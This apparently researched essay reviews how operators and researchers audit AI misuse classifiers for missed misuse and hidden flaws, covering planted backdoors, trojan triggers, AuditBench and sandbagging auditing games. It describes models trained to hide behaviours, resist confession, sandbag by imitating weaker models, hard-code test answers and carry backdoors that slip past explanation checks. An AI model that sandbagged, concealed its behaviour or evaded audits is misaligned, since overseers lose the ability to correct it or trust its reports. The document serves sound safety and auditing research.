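People affected by false positives complain to operators, but an attacker who gets past a classifier has reason not to report it, so operators' records overrepresent false positives relative to missed misuse. Anthropic could easily see that its biology classifier was blocking too much, and it fixed much of the problem within two months. The misuse found through self-assessment had produced no comparable complaints.

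A classifier can stop running without anyone noticing. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, contractors had 133 million chats with Anthropic's models while the biology classifiers were not running. Identifying harmful chats afterwards required going back to the raw transcripts. Anthropic also acknowledged that before April 2026, a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of its contractors.

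Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people sent in the affected period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, including 757 from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. That is reassuring if Sonnet 5 flagged everything harmful, but staff would not have seen any harmful transcripts it missed. The biology classifier wasn't running, so reading its weights could not have exposed the failure, but a simple alarm that went off when a stream of traffic produced no classifier scores might have.

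Operators could estimate how much misuse they miss by comparing two detectors. Suppose one finds 80 confirmed cases, another finds 60, and 40 of these cases are found by both. The first detector caught 40 of the second's 60 cases, or two-thirds. If it caught the same share of all misuse, there would be 120 cases in total. The two detectors found 100 different cases, so about 20 would remain undiscovered.

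Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations. It assumes that the detectors make independent mistakes, and the estimate will be too low if they tend to miss the same cases. Two text classifiers trained on similar examples would be a poor choice. A text classifier and an activation probe, like the pair in Anthropic's January 2026 system, might be better. Even then, both might miss a kind of misuse that was absent from their training data.

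## Controlled tests of whether interpretability tools find hidden flaws

Nobody knows how many flaws a real classifier has, so operators can't tell from their records how many an audit missed. Researchers therefore plant flaws in models and test whether auditors can find them. One team trains a model to fail under a certain condition, and auditors who don't know the condition try to identify it with a fixed set of tools. If some auditors can only query the model while others can also read its activations, the difference in their success rates measures how much internal access helps.

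Comparing audits with and without access to internals takes many attempts. Suppose auditors find a flaw in 7 of 20 attempts with queries alone, and in 11 of 20 when they can also read internals. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about a third of the time even if the internal tools were useless. People can attempt each test only once, since afterwards they know the answer, so recent studies often use AI agents as auditors, which researchers can restart as many times as they like.

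### Triggers planted in image classifiers

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 backdoors in a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Each had a trigger that people could recognise. Four triggers were small patches added to the picture, four were visual styles such as wood grain, and four were everyday objects. The network learned, for instance, to label some photographs containing a fork as a cicada. Each trigger required altering only one in 1,500 to 3,000 training images. The 12 backdoors together reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs by 2.9 percentage points.

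The researchers first tested 16 attribution tools, which, like SHAP, estimate how much each part of an input contributed to the output. They gave the tools photographs that contained a patch and measured how closely the highlighted area matched it. Most of the tools did little or no better than a simple edge detector, which traces the outlines in a picture without using any information about the network. The test was also easier than a real audit, because an auditor looking for an unknown trigger has no pictures of it.

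Nine other tools needed no such pictures, because they start from an output, such as "cicada", and generate images that push the network towards it. Casper and colleagues showed these images to 1,000 people, who had to pick each trigger from eight options. With the best method, people were right 49% of the time. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, so if people guessed whenever they didn't recognise a trigger, they recognised it only about 42% of the time. No tool helped people to identify the style triggers.

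The following year, the researchers invited others to improve on their results. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that one entry beat the 49% record. Entrants could also try to name four secret triggers, all everyday objects. Two of the five entries named all four, two named three and one named one. No entry solved the problem of the style triggers.

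Both entries that named all four compared the network with a clean one. One of them listed concepts that affected the altered network's output but not the clean network's. Robust Intelligence used a similar comparison to find Prompt-Guard's weakness. This method works best when a supplier has fine-tuned a public model, because the auditor can download the original. If both versions have the same shortcut, comparing them won't reveal it.

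### A weakness that nobody planted

OpenAI's researchers found an accidental flaw in CLIP, which Stable Diffusion's safety filter later relied on. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, 2021), they examined what activated individual neurons. Many neurons responded to one concept in very different forms, including photographs, drawings and symbols.

OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* reports that some neurons in CLIP respond alike to a thing and a symbol of it. The researchers suspected that this would make the model easy to mislead, since the activation of such a neuron doesn't show which of the two is present. They confirmed this in experiments by getting CLIP to make absurd classifications. The method worked on ordinary photographs and required no special technology. They also found neurons with prejudiced associations, such as one that linked the Middle East with terrorism.

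Researchers found a new, exploitable weakness in CLIP by examining its internals, then confirmed it with a test on the model. OpenAI published the finding while still deciding whether to release the larger versions of CLIP. But there was no comparison group of people who only sent queries, and someone experimenting with unusual pictures might well have found the same weakness.

Examining neurons one at a time also missed some of what CLIP had learned. CLIP could often recognise that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, but the researchers never found a neuron for the city. They think the model stores this information across many neurons.

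### Auditing games with language models

*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) analyses a 2023 competition in which the organisers planted triggers in a language model that made it produce specific outputs. Entrants were given the outputs and had to recover the triggers. Finding some input that produced the output was much easier than finding the planted trigger. The organisers counted these unintended triggers as failures to recover the real one, but they would work just as well for an attacker.

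In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit faults in how its training scored answers. In an "auditing game", three of four human teams discovered this hidden objective. Four teams are too few to separate the value of a tool from the skill of the people using it, so Anthropic later had AI agents play the same game repeatedly.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found a model's hidden flaw 13% of the time. Agents tended to fixate on their first idea. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search engine for the model's training data were key to success. This is one of the better results in favor of access to a model's internals, but it covers only one flaw in one model, and the researchers had also used the same test to develop the agents.

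Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a much broader test, *AuditBench*. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. For each behaviour they used two kinds of training material and two methods of teaching the model not to confess, which made 56 models. An AI investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 audited every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It ended each audit with ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and the audit succeeded if any guess was right.

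The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of audits with ordinary conversation alone. The three best tools raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%, and none of them used the model's internals. With each tool, a second AI model wrote many varied inputs for the audited model, and the investigator received all the results. Without the second model's help, the same three techniques did no better than conversation, because the investigator used them too little or used them badly.

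The value of internal tools depended on how the researchers had trained the model. The table shows how much five such tools, including sparse autoencoders and steering, changed the average success rate compared with conversation alone.

| Training material | Training against confession | Average change with an internal tool |
|---|---|---|
| Documents describing the behaviour | Weaker | +6.7 points |
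| Conversations demonstrating the behaviour | Weaker | Less than 1 point |
| Documents describing the behaviour | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Conversations demonstrating the behaviour | Stronger | −3.8 points |

Sheshadri and colleagues took the idea of training on documents from Marks's game, and that kind of training may help explain why internal tools did well in the game. On the hardest models, which were trained on conversations and with the stronger method for preventing confession, no tool of any kind improved the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

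An extra tool can make an audit worse by distracting the investigator. Steering the models towards honesty, for example, often made them report faults they didn't have, so the investigator wasted time on false leads and its success rate fell to 22.3%. In other audits, a tool produced the right clue but the investigator didn't understand it. One model cheated on programming tests by hard-coding the expected answers. The sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of such tests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about coding.

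A sparse autoencoder also helped in some cases. One group of models expressed a dislike of AI regulation only when discussing specific laws. On one of these models, the investigator found the behaviour in 1 of 16 audits by conversation and in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder. The autoencoder's features pointed the investigator towards the subject of regulation. With each of two query tools, however, the investigator found the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits.

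These results may depend as much on Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, as on the tools. A more capable investigator might interpret the autoencoder's features correctly, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that how researchers package a tool may matter less as agents improve.

### False alarms and decoys

In AuditBench, the investigator was told that every model had a hidden behaviour, but a real auditor also has to recognise a sound model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested this at the UK AI Security Institute. One team prepared five models. Two were sandbagging, meaning they deliberately did badly on some tests. The other three were honest, but the team gave them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

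The auditors spent 160 person-hours studying the models through queries and activation probes. They classified one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three honest models. Coin flips would have averaged 2.5 correct. The queries failed because the sandbaggers had learned to imitate a model that really was weaker. The probes did better and correctly flagged one sandbagger on many tests, but they also responded to the honest models' odd habits. The auditors found the probe results hard to trust because they had no good way to check them.

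In a second phase of 80 person-hours, the auditors could also retrain the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. It also improved some of the honest models, so the auditors still classified only two of the five correctly. The operator of a misuse classifier might accept that, because repairing a flaw is often more important than knowing whether it was there. But the operator would need a correct example from a task the flaw affects, because training on tests where the models weren't sandbagging didn't work.

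Auditors do much better against models that aren't trying to hide their flaws. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an AI agent identified all three saboteurs and correctly judged the other two models harmless. By contrast, *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that auditors querying a model never found its planted loyalty unless they knew whom it served.

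### Models that return only a score

A misuse classifier usually outputs a label or a number, which makes it simpler to audit than a chatbot in that respect. The closest controlled test of a model like this comes from medicine. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained eight models to predict how stroke patients would fare from 25 facts about each patient. They then made 24 copies with one flaw each and had GPT-6 Astra audit each of the 32 models three times. GPT-6 Astra could only enter data for invented patients and read the model's predictions.

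The flaws were of three kinds. Some models underestimated the risk for one group of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and some had a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary point, such as a particular age. To create the first kind, the researchers subtracted 1 from the affected group's total before applying the sigmoid function. A patient in that group whose predicted risk would be 50% without the flaw would instead get 27%. A guard model that gave low scores to one type of harmful text would have a similar fault.

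GPT-6 Astra found the flaw in 69 of 72 audits, with a median time of 16 minutes. All three failures were on the model with the smallest reversal. The three audits of each model always agreed, so the effective sample size is 24, and the 95% interval for the success rate is 80% to 99%. A conventional program that Liu and Yang wrote for the purpose found all 24 flaws. They knew which three kinds of flaw to look for when they wrote it, and they described the same three in their instructions to GPT-6 Astra, so neither result shows how well an auditor would detect a kind of flaw that nobody had described in advance.

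The audits also reported many other problems. Of 1,089 reported problems that a program could check, 60% failed the check. Most of these were real effects that were too small to pass, but 15% of the checkable reports described something that wasn't in the model. On the eight models without planted flaws, 21 of 24 audits still reported at least one problem. The auditor nearly always listed a planted flaw first, but for models without one, the first problem it listed was more often wrong than right. An operator would need to test each report on the running model, which a program can do with little compute.

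Liu and Yang gave the auditor the weights of only two models, neither of which had a planted flaw. The weights hardly improved its description of what those models computed. Their earlier study, *Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026), tested more directly whether access to weights helps an auditor, using simulated clinical networks. AI auditors that could run calculations did equally well with and without the weights. However, the largest of those networks had 38,401 weights, and LeanGuard, a small guard model, has about ten thousand times as many.

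AI models can also inspect another model's weights without running it. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), GPT-6 Astra read the weights of small language models as plain text. It picked out a model poisoned during training in 10 of 10 attempts, one poisoned afterwards in 7 of 10, and a malicious add-on in 23 of 32 cases. It never found the trigger or described the bad behaviour. An operator could use such a warning to reject a supplier's classifier, but couldn't confirm the flaw with a test or tell the supplier what to fix.

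An AI model's ability to work out what a network has learned may depend on familiar patterns. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026), a model misidentified a network trained on pictures of fast food as one trained on CIFAR-10, a well-known collection of animal and vehicle photographs. Ahmed concludes that the model recognises patterns it has seen before, and found no evidence that it can trace how an unfamiliar network works.

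### Backdoors in text classifiers

Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, trained two language models with 7 billion weights to classify text and planted backdoors in them. One of the five data sets was Jigsaw's collection of toxic comments, so the experiment included the kind of classifier that moderators use. Before any defence was applied, the triggers produced the attacker's chosen label at least 98.7% of the time.

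Liu and Zou looked for these attacks using only queries, by asking the classifier to explain each verdict. Their method scores each explanation by the share of its meaningful words that don't appear in the text. If four of five meaningful words appear, the explanation scores 0.2. The method also uses a second measure of similarity and keeps whichever result is more favorable to the explanation. It flags explanations that score unusually high compared with those for 256 trustworthy examples.

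On the toxic comments, only 1.3% to 1.9% of attacks succeeded against the check, which wrongly flagged 2.5% to 3.7% of clean text. That is a strong result for a simple check, but it would mean at least 25,000 false flags per million clean comments. The result also depended on the attacker not having prepared for the check. In a separate test on news articles, the researchers trained the classifier to give plausible explanations along with the false labels. With the threshold set to flag 10% of clean text, 69% to 92% of these attacks succeeded. A more elaborate check that questioned the classifier several times reduced this to between 46% and 63%.

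The experiment had no white-box group, so it can't show whether reading the classifiers' internals would have worked better. The check also examines one text at a time, so it can't reveal the backdoor until somebody uses the trigger in an attack. If that attack got past the check, the operator would get no warning.

### From planted flaws to real filters

Planted flaws may be easier to find than accidental ones. Casper and colleagues note that planting a backdoor tends to create an unusually strong link between the trigger and the output. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow fine-tuning changes a small part of a model in ways that researchers can easily interpret. Accidental flaws may be weaker or more spread out. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) therefore leaves open whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours also helps with natural ones.

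In other ways planted flaws are harder to find than accidental ones, which nobody trains a model to hide. The sandbagging models had learned to imitate a weaker model, and stronger training against confession made AuditBench's models harder to audit. WildGuard's refusal shortcut, by contrast, was visible in its training labels, evidence of a kind that few of these controlled tests gave auditors. The difficult tests are more relevant to an operator who worries about a dishonest supplier, but that operator would still have no protection against the backdoors that cryptographers have proved undetectable.

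Queries probably won't work as well on most filters as they did in AuditBench. Its best tools worked partly by getting the model to write text that resembled its training material. For example, the model that praised Anthropic's researchers invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which exposed the hidden behavior. A classifier that returns only a score can't produce such text, although a guard built on a language model might if the auditor can make it write freely.

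The stroke models' outputs are closer to those of filters, but their inputs are much simpler. An auditor could change the 25 facts about a patient one at a time. Text has no such list, so an auditor has to guess which features matter or hope that a test sample includes them. If a flaw affects 6% of texts, 50 random texts have a 95% chance of including an affected one. If it affects one text in a million, the auditor would need about 3 million texts for the same chance.

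Reading a model's internals should help most with such rare flaws, since it doesn't depend on finding the trigger by chance. There is little evidence for this so far. The ICML 2026 workshop study used neurons in small classifiers to predict failures in a larger guard, but it started from attacks that already worked.

None of these tests included an attacker working at the same time, so none measured whether the auditor or the attacker would find the flaw first. If an AI agent can find a flaw in 16 minutes with queries alone, so can anyone who can query the filter freely. The operator's advantage is then that it can start before launch, and can limit queries and ban accounts afterwards. If finding the flaw takes internal access and something like the 240 person-hours spent in the sandbagging game, an operator who keeps the weights private has a real advantage, but only if the audit succeeds.

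A direct test would compare two equally skilled teams, one with access to a filter's weights and the other only to its verdicts, and record how long each took to find a failure that could be reproduced on the running system. Nobody seems to have published such a test on a misuse classifier.
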